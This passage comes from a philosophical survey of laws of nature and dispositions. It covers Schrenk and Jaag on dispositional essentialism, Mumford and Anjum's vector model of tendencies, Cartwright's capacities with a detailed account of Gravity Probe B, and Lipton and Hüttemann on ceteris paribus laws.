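This seems to remove the contradiction, but Schrenk has two remaining worries. One is that, to guarantee the manifestation, C must exclude every interferer that could arrive in time, including ones that don't actually exist. The necessity therefore connects almost the whole state of a thing's surroundings at one time with a later event. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's arguments in the 1970s, which made necessity in nature respectable again, concerned timeless facts such as that water is H₂O. They don't obviously extend to one event following another.

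Schrenk's other worry is that this necessity seems fragile. If electrons are necessarily negative, then an electron is negative in a magnetic field, next to a neutron, and in any other circumstance we add. But if we add a mask to a power and its stimulus, the manifestation may not follow. The repaired claim passes this test too, because a mask contradicts C and so can't provide a counterexample. Schrenk argues, however, that it passes only because C excludes every addition that would make it fail. He leaves open whether the essentialist is entitled to say "necessarily". Mumford and Anjum conclude that she is not, and that powers only tend toward their effects.

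The view needs one more change to account for chance. An unstable nucleus in ideal conditions may or may not decay within an hour, so its nature can't necessitate the decay. Ellis and Lierse say that its nature fixes the *probability* of decay in any given period, and that this gives a statistical law. The power then necessitates a probability, which nobody can observe in a single case.

### Jaag's doubt about essences

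A deeper objection is that a property can't explain the behaviour that makes it what it is. In *Causal Structuralism, Dispositional Actualism, and Counterfactual Conditionals*, Eagle (2009) argued that essentialists can't hold both that a property's causal role makes it the property it is and that such roles explain natural necessity. In *Dispositional essentialism and the grounding of natural modality*, Jaag (2014) found a similar tension between the essentialists' core claim and their explanations.

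Vogt sets out Jaag's argument in detail. Applied to an electron, it starts from the essentialist's claim that the electron would repel another electron *because* it is charged. Here "because" means that the electron's charge *grounds* this conditional, or makes it true, rather than causes it. The essentialist also says that behaving in this way is part of the essence of charge. Jaag infers that the electron's being charged depends on the conditional for being the fact that it is. But whatever grounds something must be more fundamental than it, and nothing is more fundamental than what its own essence depends on, so the charge can't ground the conditional.

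Vogt first replies that the essence of charge concerns charged things in general rather than this electron in particular. To get from that general claim to a fact about one electron, Jaag also needs the principle that facts inherit essential connections from the properties they involve. That principle has some appeal, but an essentialist could reject it.

Her main reply is that the argument uses "more fundamental" in two senses. One thing can be more fundamental than another because it grounds the other, or because the other's essence depends on it, and these two orderings may run in opposite directions. Her example is the Portuguese man o' war, which is a colony of smaller organisms called zooids. We can at least coherently suppose that a zooid is essentially part of its particular colony, so that its essence depends on the colony. Yet the colony exists because of what its zooids are like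 and how they work together. If that is possible, the essence of charge could depend on the conditional while charge still grounds the conditional.

Ashley Coates gives a simpler version of the objection, on which grounding and essence are both forms of dependence, and dependence can't be circular. Vogt doubts that grounding is a form of dependence in the relevant sense. The fact that someone was a philosopher holds because Quine was one, but it doesn't depend on Quine, since any other philosopher would also make it true. She also points to possible cases of mutual dependence. The evacuation of Dunkirk may be essentially part of the Second World War, and that war may essentially include the evacuation.

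Vogt's replies seem to show that essentialism is coherent. Even so, some philosophers have given up the claim about essence. They say that charge is a quality that grounds dispositions without consisting in them, and some of them also hold that laws are efficient summaries.

There is still some reason to doubt how much essentialism explains. If charge is only the disposition to repel, then saying that a ball repels its neighbour because it is charged is like saying that a medicine makes people drowsy because it is soporific. The essentialist's best answer is that charge is a single property that accounts for the force at every distance and on every other charge. But that answer requires the general disposition, and Vetter showed that Bird's derivation covers only the specific ones.

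## The view that powers tend toward their effects without necessitating them

Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum agree with dispositional essentialists that the world contains real powers, but deny that a power ever has to produce its effect. On their view, which they developed at length in *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011), a struck match *tends* to light, and this tendency is more than a bare possibility but less than a guarantee. They think Hume misled his opponents by assuming that anyone who believes in powers must also believe in necessary connections.

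### A third kind of modality

Philosophers call possibility and necessity kinds of *modality*. Anjum and Mumford (2014), in *Powers as Causal Truthmakers*, add a third kind, dispositional modality, and relate it to the other two with three rules:

- If a thing is disposed to do something, it is possible that it does it.
- A thing is not disposed to do everything that is possible. It is logically possible for a struck match to turn into a chicken, but no match is disposed to.
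- If a thing is disposed to do something, it is not necessary that it does it.

The third rule means that tendency is not a weaker form of necessity. In standard modal logic, whatever is necessary is also possible, but on this view nothing necessary is a tendency, because something could always block a tendency. Water is necessarily H₂O, so it has no tendency to be H₂O.

The view also differs from Vetter's, on which a vase is fragile if it can break easily enough, because Anjum and Mumford don't explain tendencies in terms of possibilities. They think we understand tendencies first, from experience, then reach the idea of pure possibility by imagining ever weaker tendencies and the idea of strict necessity by imagining ever more dependable ones.

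### Adding up powers

In *A Powerful Theory of Causation*, Anjum and Mumford (2010) represent each power at work as a vector. Its direction shows which outcome the power tends toward, and its length shows how strongly. Adding the vectors gives the overall tendency, and the effect occurs when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose that striking a dry match contributes +5 toward lighting and that the threshold is 4. In still air the total is 5, so the match lights. A gust of wind contributes −3, reducing the total to 2, so the match doesn't light. If a rougher striking surface then contributes +2, the total is 4 and the match lights despite the wind. Striking the match contributes +5 in all three cases.

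The wind is *additive* interference, because it leaves the other powers alone and adds one that opposes them. Damp is *subtractive*, because it removes part of the original cause. If it reduces the match's own contribution from +5 to +2, the total is again 2. The distinction is roughly the one between a mask and a fink that removes a disposition.

Anjum and Mumford take another example from the philosopher Peter Geach. A heater can bring a room to 25 degrees in an hour, and a refrigeration unit can bring it to 10. They suppose that the room reaches 15 when both are running. Addition gives this result if the room starts at 20 degrees, since the heater contributes +5 and the refrigerator −10. But if the heater had a thermostat, it would work harder when the refrigerator was on, and we could no longer assume that its contribution stayed the same. The model works best where powers don't affect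 each other in this way, as with forces. Anjum and Mumford accept that in many cases, including the match, we may not be able to put numbers on the contributions at all.

The clamped balls fit the model easily, since it represents the electric force and the clamp's force as equal and opposite arrows that add up to zero. Mumford and Anjum say causation occurs even though nothing moves, as when two books lean against each other.

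In *Causes as Powers* (McKitrick, Marmodoro and colleagues 2013), a symposium on the 2011 book, Jennifer McKitrick raises two problems for the model. First, it has no arrow for a power that is not yet at work, such as the power of a match in its box to light, and it doesn't explain how striking the match activates that power. Second, Mumford and Anjum hold that even the total is only a tendency, so a total of 5 against a threshold of 4 is compatible with the match not lighting. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of a threshold as simply the point at which the effect occurs, since a match that lights at 4 should also light at 5.

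### The argument from added interference

Their main argument against necessity has two premises:

1. If some causes necessitated an effect, the effect would follow whenever those causes were present, whatever else was present too.
2. Whenever some causes produce an effect, there could also have been something else that left them all in place and prevented the effect.
3. So causes do not necessitate their effects, even when they produce them.

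The first premise relies on the same feature of necessity as Schrenk's worry about essentialism, which is that no added detail can make a necessary claim false. Philosophers call adding details in this way *strengthening the antecedent*. "If you strike this match, it will light" is not necessary, because it becomes false when we add that a strong wind is blowing.

The second premise requires additive interference, which leaves all the original causes in place. If humid air dampened the match, a critic could say that one of the original causes, its dryness, was gone. The wind leaves the match dry, the oxygen present and the striking just as hard. Anjum and Mumford also describe a lumberjack who cuts a wedge out of a tree so that gravity will bring it down. A cyclone could carry the tree into the air even though the cut and gravity would remain.

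Hume thought some effects were certain, such as that nobody will hold a hand in a fire until it burns away. Anjum and Mumford answer that a person who feels no pain could do so. Gravity is a harder case, because massive bodies seem always to have a tendency to attract each other. Anjum and Mumford reply that gravity is this tendency, not its cause. Gravity causes movement, which other forces can prevent.

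The reply about gravity is plausible, but it also shows how hard it would be to find a counterexample. Anjum and Mumford treat the possibility of prevention as a criterion for causation, so if nothing could prevent an outcome, they would call the link identity or classification rather than causation. Their conclusion that causes never necessitate their effects therefore depends partly on how they use the word "cause".

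Ioannidis, Livanios and Psillos, in *Causal Necessitation and Dispositional Modality* (2020), object to the first premise. If "whatever else was present" has no limits, it includes the absence of the effect. Nobody would say that boiling water, together with the water's not evaporating, causes it to evaporate, so every cause fails the test trivially. Anjum and Mumford limit the test to natural processes, but the critics suspect that this limit relies on the idea of a tendency, which the argument is supposed to support. This objection doesn't seem very damaging, because we can know that gusts of wind occur, and that they leave matches dry, without any theory of tendencies.

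### Whether the complete cause necessitates

A more serious reply is that the argument considers only part of the cause. Ioannidis, Livanios and Psillos agree that striking a match doesn't necessitate its lighting. They think the lighting is necessitated by a whole cluster of conditions, including the oxygen, the dryness and the absence of wind. If a wind blows, a different cause has replaced that cluster, so it isn't surprising that the effect is different too.

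One of Anjum and Mumford's several answers is that nobody could finish the list of absent interferers, because there could always be another that we left out. This seems right about any list of particular interferers, but a critic can replace the list with a general clause saying that nothing else is at work.

Anjum and Mumford respond that this clause assumes that the complete cause necessitates its effect, and avoids the test by forbidding any addition. The clause would be empty if it meant only that nothing stops the match from lighting, but it can instead specify which powers are at work and that there are no others. Their own comparison helps to show the difference. The table, chairs and books in a room don't guarantee that it contains no hippopotamus, since there could be one as well. But those objects do guarantee it when combined with the fact that they are everything in the room,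 and that fact is informative even though it doesn't mention hippopotamuses.

Another answer is that absences are not causes, because what isn't there has no powers. If you forget your umbrella, the rain makes you wet, not the missing umbrella. We mention the umbrella because it would have kept the rain off. On this view, the absence of wind doesn't help to light the match either. Ioannidis, Livanios and Psillos point out that scientists often need conditions such as "no other force acts on the body". They add that such a condition could be made true by the positive fact that the forces already mentioned are all the relevant ones. It is also unclear why the condition has to be a cause. If the powers at work, together with the fact that there are no others, guarantee the effect, then the whole situation necessitates it, even if only the powers count as causes.

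In *Powers, Necessitation, and Time*, Westland (2015) argues that the vector model itself relies on a clause stating that every power at work has been included, because we can't calculate a total without it. If the only contribution is +5, the total is 5 and passes the threshold of 4. Adding −3 gives a different set of powers with a different total, so we can't infer from it what happens when +5 is the only contribution. Westland concludes that the argument from added interference is self-refuting when combined with the model.

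"Self-refuting" seems too strong, because the argument still shows that the +5 alone doesn't guarantee the effect in every setting. But few defenders of necessity would deny this. They claim that complete situations necessitate effects, which the argument doesn't refute. Mumford and Anjum even allow that determinism may be true, so that the state of the world at one time fixes everything that follows. They say only that causation would not be what fixes it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether "cause" refers to the powers at work or to the whole situation.

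### Schrenk's proposal that dispositions push

Even if complete situations necessitate their effects, we still need to know what a power does when something masks it. Schrenk, in *Hic Rhodos, Hic Salta* (2008), compares two electrons at rest. One is far from any field. The other is in an electric field and a gravitational field that pull it equally hard in opposite directions. Both have the same dispositions and neither accelerates, but something is clearly happening to the second that isn't happening to the first. The first electron's dispositions are untriggered, like the solubility of sugar in a dry jar, whereas the second's are triggered but masked, like uranium's disposition to chain-react when boron rods are lowered into it.

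Schrenk argues that necessity can't explain this difference. Ellis held that the stimulus of a power necessitates its manifestation. If the stimulus alone does so, the manifestation should occur even when there is a mask, and it doesn't. If the stimulus does so only when nothing interferes, the necessity has no bearing on the masked case.

Schrenk suggests that we think of a triggered disposition as pushing toward its manifestation, much as a Newtonian force pushes a body. A push acts here and now, and another push can balance it. He doesn't claim that every disposition exerts a literal force, which would be hard to believe of irritability, for example. Some everyday dispositions do depend on forces between molecules. Salt dissolves because water molecules pull its charged particles apart. He also admits that modern physics often does without forces. General relativity replaces gravitational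 force with the geometry of space and time, and other theories use energy instead.

This argument seems stronger than the argument from added interference, because it doesn't depend on what we count as the complete cause. But an essentialist can accept that there is a push and say that the power necessitates the push, as in the component-force version of essentialism that Corry discussed. That version is close to Anjum and Mumford's own account of gravity, on which the attraction is always there and only the movement can fail to occur.

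### Tendencies, probabilities and hedged necessities

Anjum and Mumford give two reasons for denying that a tendency is just a probability. The first is that a cause can lower the probability of its own effect. In an example they take from Cartwright, who credits it to Germund Hesslow, a contraceptive pill can cause blood clots. But pregnancy is even more likely to cause them, so by preventing pregnancy the pill may lower a woman's overall chance of a clot. The pill still tends to cause clots, and sometimes does. This is a problem for accounts on which a cause must raise the overall probability of its effect. Gebharter and Fischer's account can avoid it, since they require an increase only in some context, such as among women who would not have become pregnant anyway.

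*What Tends to Be*, Anjum and Mumford's 2018 book, which Psillos and Ioannidis reviewed, gives a second reason to distinguish tendencies from probabilities. Unlike a probability, which can't exceed 1, a tendency's strength has no upper limit. If a stone is just heavy enough to break a window, a stone twice as heavy is more than enough, which Anjum and Mumford call *overdisposing*.

A tendency also differs from a hedged necessity, such as "a struck match must light unless something interferes". The hedged claim doesn't specify what the striking does in a wind, whereas on the vector model it still contributes +5. In still air, however, the argument from added interference gives no reason to prefer the tendency to the hedged necessity. In a passage Westland quotes, Mumford and Anjum say their argument is compatible with identical powers always producing identical results in identical contexts.

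Besides the *external* principle that something could always interfere, the 2018 book defends an *internal* principle that an effect may fail to occur even when all the conditions are right and nothing interferes. Radioactive decay is one of its models. Psillos and Ioannidis object that a moving body could then depart from uniform motion with no force acting on it, contrary to the law of inertia. The internal principle distinguishes tendencies from hedged necessities, but the examples of the wind and the cyclone don't support it, and cases of pure chance show only that some causes behave this way.

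### Whether the third modality is explained or only named

In *Dispositional modality*, Mumford and Anjum (2011) admit that calling dispositionality a tendency "offers little by way of illumination", because "tendency" is itself a dispositional word. They think that it can't be defined in other terms, and that we learn what a tendency is from experience, by exercising our own powers and feeling other things act on us.

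Leaving dispositional modality undefined isn't unreasonable, since philosophers commonly define possibility and necessity in terms of each other, and every theory has to leave something undefined. But the three rules for dispositional modality are not very informative, because "likely but not certain" also satisfies them. What is likely is possible, not everything possible is likely, and what is uncertain is not necessary. Anjum and Mumford acknowledge that their rules allow more than one interpretation. To separate tendencies from likelihoods, they must rely on what powers are supposed to do, such as making the same contribution in different settings. The vector model therefore explains more about what a tendency is than the logic does.

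### What a law claims and what could count against it

On this view, as on Mill's, a law states a tendency and needs no qualification. A heated iron bar tends to expand, for example, but one in a tight vice may bend instead. Anjum and Mumford think the only worthwhile use of "ceteris paribus" is to indicate such a tendency. "Smoking causes cancer" means that smoking disposes people toward cancer, which is true even though many smokers never get it.

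A claim about a tendency is therefore harder to refute than a claim about what always happens. Anjum and Mumford say that a tendency can show up as a raised rate of some outcome. Psillos and Ioannidis reply that a raised rate could be luck, and that a real tendency might never raise the rate at all. Observed rates can mislead us about probabilities too, since a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, but if we know the probability we can calculate how unlikely such a result is. If a match has a 90 per cent chance of lighting when struck, ten independent failures in a row have a chance of one in ten billion, so they would be strong evidence against the claim. We can't do this calculation if we know only that the match tends to light. According to Psillos and Ioannidis, even knowing that the tendency is strong enough to produce the effect doesn't help, because Anjum and Mumford don't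 say what probability that strength implies.

The vector model offers a better test where we can measure contributions. If striking a match contributes +5 in still air, it should also contribute +5 in a wind, and only the wind should account for the difference between the totals. If we measured a contribution of +5 in one setting and +1 in the other, with the same match struck equally hard, the results would count against the claim that a single stable power was at work in both.

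## The view that experiments measure capacities

Nancy Cartwright thinks scientists already look for stable contributions of this kind. She attributes them to *capacities*, which things carry from one setting to another. In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989) and *The Dappled World* (1999), she argued that scientists measure capacities in experiments and rely on them elsewhere, and that this practice would make no sense if laws were only regularities.

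### Capacities and the machines that produce regularities

Philosophers usually tie a disposition to one kind of manifestation, as they tie fragility to breaking. Cartwright uses the word "capacity" instead because a capacity can manifest in endlessly many ways. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of *The Dappled World*, she points out that Coulomb's law determines no motion until we describe the surroundings. Towfic Shomar designed an arrangement for her in which repulsion brings two electrons closer together. Both start at rest in a cylinder with one open end. One stays trapped while the repulsion drives the other out into a magnetic field. The field steers it into a side chamber, where it ends up closer to the trapped electron than it was at the start.

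Cartwright uses taxes as an economic example. Taxes usually raise prices, but Harold Hotelling showed in 1932 that a tax on one good can lower its price if firms and buyers can switch to another. Suppose that a tax of $1 a crate leads firms to make 30 fewer crates of the taxed good and 20 more of a rival good. If each missing crate raises the taxed good's price by 1 cent and each extra crate of the rival lowers it by 2 cents, the first change adds 30 cents and the second subtracts 40, so the taxed good becomes 10 cents cheaper. Cartwright says that the same capacity is at work whether the price goes up or down.

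Cartwright thinks regular behaviour needs a *nomological machine*, her term for a stable arrangement of parts with stable capacities, shielded from outside disturbance. The Sun and a single planet form one. Gravity keeps the planet on an ellipse as long as no other body pulls on it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the law of gravity and concluded that they had left something out of the arrangement, which turned out to be Neptune. Cartwright therefore takes capacities to be basic and holds that regularities occur only where there is a suitable machine, whether natural or engineered.

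### The argument from shielded experiments

Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Scientists build rare, shielded conditions and measure what a cause does there.
2. They use the result to predict, explain and design things in places without the shielding, where the cause often has a different overall outcome.
3. This practice is reasonable, and it often succeeds.
4. It is reasonable only if the experiment measured something that the cause carries with it and contributes in those other places.
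5. So these experiments measure capacities.

Someone who thinks laws are only regularities can accept the first three steps of the argument, so the case against that view depends on the fourth. If an experiment established only that charged balls move apart inside a certain vacuum chamber, the engineer who designs the clamp could not use the result, because the balls she is clamping are not in the chamber and will not move.

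Cartwright thinks a wider regularity cannot fill the gap. "Masses attract each other" is false if "attract" means that they move toward each other, since many masses don't, but true if it means that they pull on each other, whatever motion results. She compares the verb "to court", which means to try to win someone's affection, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A law that uses "attract" in this sense holds very widely, but it already ascribes a capacity.

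The fourth step is still an inference to the best explanation of a practice, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Critics who think physics already has strict laws can say that the same law applies inside and outside the shielding, with no need for capacities.

### The design of Gravity Probe B

One of Cartwright's examples is a Stanford experiment that sent four gyroscopes into space. *The Dappled World*, written before the launch, mentions the model the team had built to predict the gyroscopes' behaviour, and she returned to the experiment years later in *A Philosopher Looks at Science*.

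General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that a gyroscope orbiting the Earth will slowly change direction relative to the distant stars. The Earth's mass curves the space-time that the gyroscope moves through, which causes the *geodetic* drift. The Earth's rotation also drags space-time around with it, which causes the *frame-dragging* drift. Leonard Schiff calculated both in 1960. In an orbit over the poles, the two drifts are at right angles, so one instrument can measure them separately. At a height of 642 kilometres, the predicted geodetic drift is 6,606.1 milliarcseconds a year, or a little under two thousandths of a degree. The predicted frame-dragging drift is 39.2 milliarcseconds a year, which would turn a gyroscope full circle in about 33 million years.

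To detect anything so small, the team had to nearly eliminate every other influence on the gyroscopes. Everitt (1988), in *The Stanford Relativity Gyroscope Experiment*, called this the "near zero" principle, and Everitt, DeBra and colleagues (2011), in *Gravity Probe B*, describe how they applied it. Each gyroscope was a quartz sphere 38 millimetres across with a thin coat of niobium. Electric forces held the sphere clear of its housing. Liquid helium kept the instrument at 1.8 degrees above absolute zero, cold enough for niobium to superconduct. A spinning superconductor produces a weak magnetic field along its axis, so the team could read the direction of spin without touching the sphere. A telescope fixed on a star, IM Pegasi, supplied the reference direction.

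Before launch, the team set limits on 133 possible disturbances and calculated that all would be negligible. Seven properties had to be especially close to zero: uneven density and imperfect roundness in the spheres, patches of voltage on their surfaces, sideways acceleration, gas pressure, trapped magnetism and electric charge.

The requirement for even density shows why the experiment had to go into space. If a sphere's centre of mass is slightly off its point of support, any sideways acceleration twists it. On the ground, gravity would have caused too much drift unless the two points were within about 10⁻¹⁹ metres of each other, less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. The satellite used one floating gyroscope as a guide and fired small helium thrusters to cancel the drag of the thin air. This reduced the acceleration to a hundred-billionth of Earth's gravity, so the two points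 could be up to 11 nanometres apart, a tolerance the makers of the spheres achieved.

### What the gyroscopes did

The satellite was launched in April 2004 and collected data for nearly a year. The team then spent 46 days deliberately disturbing the gyroscopes to find out how they responded.

Six of the seven properties met their requirements, but the voltage patches caused serious trouble. The team had studied some effects of patches before launch, but it had not foreseen how strongly patches on a sphere and patches on its housing would pull on each other. Although the spheres were almost perfectly round, their electrical surfaces were uneven. One resulting torque, or twisting force, acted whenever a gyroscope's axis pointed in a slightly different direction from the spacecraft's, and was 200 to 500 times as strong as the team had predicted from the shape of the spheres. Another occurred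 when a sphere's wobble became synchronized with the spacecraft's slow roll. It could shift a gyroscope by 100 milliarcseconds in a day or two, more than frame-dragging would in two years. The wobble also changed gradually during the mission, which made the magnetic readings harder to calibrate.

The team therefore had to work out what the torques had contributed and subtract it. During the 46 days of tests, it pointed the spacecraft at known angles away from the star and measured how strongly the gyroscopes responded. The misalignment torque moves a gyroscope only at right angles to the misalignment, so the team could also attribute any drift along the misalignment to relativity, except during the resonances. Each sphere had trapped a little magnetism as it cooled, an unwanted imperfection whose pattern stayed fixed in the surface, and the team used these patterns to follow the spheres through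 billions of turns. Everitt and colleagues remark that they could not have calculated the resonance torque without the trapped magnetism.

The final results, in milliarcseconds a year with one standard error, were as follows. All the drifts were in the predicted directions.

| | Geodetic drift | Frame-dragging drift |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 6,606.1 | 39.2 |
| Gyroscope 1 | 6,588.6 ± 31.7 | 41.3 ± 24.6 |
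| Gyroscope 2 | 6,707.0 ± 64.1 | 16.1 ± 29.7 |
| Gyroscope 3 | 6,610.5 ± 43.2 | 25.0 ± 12.1 |
| Gyroscope 4 | 6,588.7 ± 33.2 | 49.3 ± 11.4 |
| All four combined | 6,601.8 ± 18.3 | 37.2 ± 7.2 |

The geodetic result is very convincing. Its error is about 0.3 per cent, and the drift was visible in all four gyroscopes before anyone modelled the torques. The frame-dragging result is about five standard errors from zero and agrees with the prediction, but its error is 19 per cent, which is 14 times the error of about half a milliarcsecond that the team had hoped for. The data from gyroscope 2 alone would be compatible with no frame-dragging.

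The frame-dragging figure also depends heavily on the subtraction. *Time travel, Clock Puzzles and Their Experimental Tests* (2013) reports that the team presented large drifts that looked unexplained in 2007 and four years later "claimed" to have reduced the uncertainty by modelling. Evans (2016), in *The Generation of Knowledge through Experimentation in Fundamental Physics*, a philosophy thesis on the experiment, calls the new methods controversial and notes that nobody can collect the data again, but concludes that the team's claims are valid. The cross-checks support him. Separate analyses of six stretches of data from each gyroscope agreed with the combined result, and the torque strengths from the final tests matched those the team inferred from the year's data. The instrument also detected the Sun's bending of the light from IM Pegasi, at 21 ± 7 milliarcseconds against a predicted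 21.7.

Cartwright's argument applies to this experiment in two ways. The experiment took 47 years and 750 million dollars, according to *Finally, results from Gravity Probe-B* (2011), which would make little sense if physicists only wanted a fact about four spheres in one satellite. They wanted to know what rotating masses do in general, and some of them invoke frame-dragging to explain the jets of matter from galaxies. The subtraction also relies on her fourth step, because it gives the right answer only if the Earth's rotation contributed the same drift with the electrical torques acting as it would have without them.

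### Lipton's stable dispositions

Peter Lipton's *All Else Being Equal* (1999) applies a similar idea to hedged laws in general. It begins with the difficulty that many of these laws have no instances. Planets move in ellipses, all else being equal, but no planet moves in an exact ellipse, because the others pull on it. So the law can't mean that *most* planets do. Nor can "all else being equal" always mean "approximately", because a satellite that falls into the atmosphere doesn't stay anywhere near its old orbit.

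Lipton argues against the usual assumption that a hedged law is an unfinished strict one, which somebody who knew enough could complete. He imagines that God has completed one by listing every circumstance in which nothing interferes, describing each purely in terms of events, without mentioning forces or dispositions. The completed statement would have no exceptions, but in his view it would not be a law, because it would pick out the cases where, for example, the wind happened not to be blowing. If the wind had blown elsewhere, a different list would have been true.

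Lipton concludes that at least some hedged laws describe stable dispositions. An ordinary property such as roundness is either present or absent, but a disposition can be present and displayed, present but not displayed, or absent. On this view, the law that planets move in ellipses describes a pull that every planet is under all the time, so it no longer matters that no planet follows an exact ellipse. A disposition counts as lawlike if things don't lose it easily. Since stability comes in degrees, he suggests that the difference between laws and accidents may too.

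Lipton gave the name "the Humean's revenge" to his own objection about having to specify when a disposition would show. He replies that a word can refer to something in nature before anyone can define it. People could talk about water for thousands of years without knowing its chemical composition because the word referred to whatever the stuff in rivers and wells was. In the same way, "magnetic" can refer to whatever disposition our samples of magnets share, even if nobody can list the conditions under which it shows. This works well for magnetism and charge, but less well for fragility if Ellis and Lierse are right that fragile things have no single property in common.

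### Hüttemann's account of partial manifestation

Lipton's account explains what a hedged law could mean, but scientists also need to test such laws. Earman and Roberts complained in 1999 that no one had convincingly explained what makes these laws true or how evidence could confirm them, and called the situation "a royal mess". In *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics* (2014), Hüttemann tries to answer both complaints, at least for fundamental physics.

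On his account, a law describes how a system is disposed to behave on its own. The stimulus for this disposition is isolation, meaning the absence of *all* other factors, whether or not they would interfere. This avoids the circularity in the conditional view, because we can understand "nothing else is present" without knowing what would interfere. The law also needs no hedge, since every system of the relevant kind has the disposition.

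We have to decide what the system is. James Woodward objected that similar accounts would allow absurd laws, such as that all charged objects accelerate at 7 metres per second squared, because we could always attribute an exception to some electric field. Hüttemann replies that if the system is the charged object alone, any field is a disturbance, and without one the object does not accelerate at all. If the system is the object in a particular field, only other fields are disturbances, and there is again just one correct acceleration. In the case of the clamped balls, the system is the pair of balls and the clamp is the disturbance.

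No real system is completely isolated, so Hüttemann has to explain why behaviour in isolation matters. He answers that a disposition can manifest *partially*, by contributing to what a larger system does. A molecule of carbon monoxide can vibrate and rotate, and physicists calculate its energy by working out what each motion would contribute alone and adding the two. The first step up in vibration takes about 2,143 cm⁻¹ and the first step up in rotation about 4 cm⁻¹. The molecule absorbs infrared light at about 2,147 cm⁻¹ and not at 2,143 cm⁻¹, the value for vibration alone, so each disposition manifests only as a contribution to the total.

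Hüttemann calls the rule for combining the contributions of dispositions a law of composition, and it specifies those contributions exactly. For him, to contribute is just to make the difference that this law describes. He doesn't treat contributions as extra things between a disposition and the visible behaviour. If that is enough, he can avoid part of Corry's dilemma about component forces.

Partial manifestation also makes testing possible. Hüttemann compares Newton's first law, that a body moves in a straight line at a steady speed unless a force acts on it, with an invented rival, that every body rotates unless a force acts on it. Forces act on every body we can observe, so defenders of either law could explain away every failure. But we can weaken the forces and see how the motion changes. An electron moving at a million metres per second through a magnetic field of one millitesla travels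 in a circle with a radius of about 6 millimetres. In a tenth of the field, the radius is about 6 centimetres, and in a hundredth it is about 60 centimetres. The path gets steadily straighter as the field weakens, as Newton's law implies and the rival does not.

Physicists can calculate the effect of a disturbance even when nobody can weaken it. They can't make the Sun lighter to see how a comet would move without it, but the law of gravitation gives the comet's path for any mass the Sun might have, including zero.

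This method works only if the disposition shows to some extent while the disturbance is present. Suppose that a certain gunpowder burns if it contains less than 2 per cent water and otherwise doesn't burn at all. A tester who tries it at 20, 10 and 5 per cent gets three failures, as she would with sand. Her results show no trend to extrapolate, so she can learn whether the powder is explosive only by drying it to below 2 per cent. By contrast, each of the electron's three paths tests a definite prediction, and any one of them could have shown that Newton's law was wrong. A tester can still test a disposition that shows wholly or not at all, but only if she can identify and remove the mask.

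Gravity Probe B falls between these cases. The geodetic drift was clear despite the disturbances. The frame-dragging drift was only a small part of a total dominated by the torques, and the team could recover it only because they had a good model of those torques.

### Whether the same capacity acts elsewhere

One shielded result can't by itself show that the same capacity acts outside the shielding. Lipton concedes something close to this when he points out that two playing cards leaned against each other may stand, but that this is no reason to expect the next pair to stand, since they may be on a slippery table or in a wind. His example is about whether a disposition will *display* itself again, while a believer in capacities needs only the weaker claim that it will be *present*. But that claim needs evidence too. Corry suggested that some other disposition might be responsible for what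 electrons do outside the laboratory, and no measurement inside it could rule that out.

The best reply is to look for the same contribution in settings with different disturbances, as physicists have done for frame-dragging. A rotating Earth should also slowly turn the plane of a satellite's orbit. *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (2014) describes how Ciufolini and collaborators tracked the two LAGEOS satellites and reported that the effect matched the prediction to within 10 per cent. Their analysis assumed the predicted value for the geodetic effect, so it did not test both. Others have measured the geodetic effect of the Sun on the Earth and Moon to within 0.7 per cent by bouncing lasers off the Moon. The main disturbances to a quartz sphere are voltage patches, while those to a satellite's orbit include the Earth's uneven shape. It would be a remarkable coincidence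 if such different errors had all produced the values that general relativity predicts.

This reply supports capacities, but it relies mostly on agreement across settings and less on the shielded experiment. Cartwright seems to accept this. In *Aristotelian natures and the modern experimental method*, the next chapter of *The Dappled World*, she holds that knowledge of capacities and knowledge of regularities are equally fallible, and that we need each to learn more about the other. She also allows that a capacity need not be universal, since astronomers who looked for Neptune had to assume only that gravity acted between the particular bodies involved. But researchers must then find out how far each capacity extends. This is especially hard for social policies, because the result of a trial in one town may depend on conditions that another town lacks.

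Schrenk makes a related point in *Can Capacities rescue us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?*: some things can lose their dispositions, so the hedge comes back. He argues that a steel magnet loses its disposition to attract iron if it gets hot enough, so the law that all such magnets have this disposition itself has exceptions. This counts against Hüttemann's claim that dispositions remove the hedge, except where a system can't lose the disposition and remain the same kind of system. Lipton can accept the point more easily, because he requires only that the disposition be fairly stable.

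### Causes that change when combined

The argument from shielded experiments also assumes that a cause makes the same contribution when other causes are present as it does alone. Hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide can each cause terrible burns, but mixing them in the right proportions produces salt water. The two chemicals react, rather than pulling in opposite directions as the clamp and the electric force do. The mixture has neither one's capacity to burn, so each chemical is a fink for the other rather than a mask.

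In Cartwright's account, not all capacities add up like forces. Engineers combine the parts of an electric circuit by different rules, and the same parts heaped in a paper bag will not conduct a current. Economists represent the effect of price on supply by one equation and its effect on demand by another, then find the price that satisfies both. Cartwright admits that in this case it makes no sense to imagine either capacity acting alone. This seems to limit her argument, because an experiment can't isolate a capacity that never acts alone. Economists have to infer the two equations from prices and quantities that supply and demand jointly determine, which is notoriously difficult.

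Hüttemann replies that physics has laws of interaction as well as laws of composition. Each vibrating atom in a crystal affects its neighbours, so physicists can't calculate the crystal's behaviour by adding up the energies the atoms would have alone. They add further terms for the forces between neighbours, and can then predict, for example, how much heat it takes to warm the crystal by one degree. He accepts that chemistry and biology probably have no equally strict laws of composition, and suggests that his account can still work there if scientists have local rules for how contributions combine.

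Without such a rule, a measured capacity is much less useful for prediction. A finance minister who knows only that taxes have the capacity to affect prices can't tell whether a new tax will raise or lower the price of butter until somebody has studied how people buy and make butter and its substitutes. Cartwright accepts this, and says that knowledge of capacities suggests strategies but doesn't guarantee conclusions.

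## The view that there are only regularities and the systems that summarise them

Humeans accept the results of Gravity Probe B, but they don't think the satellite measured a capacity. On their view, the world consists of things with ordinary properties, arranged in space and time, and nothing makes one event follow another. Laws summarise the patterns among events, and dispositions follow from the laws.

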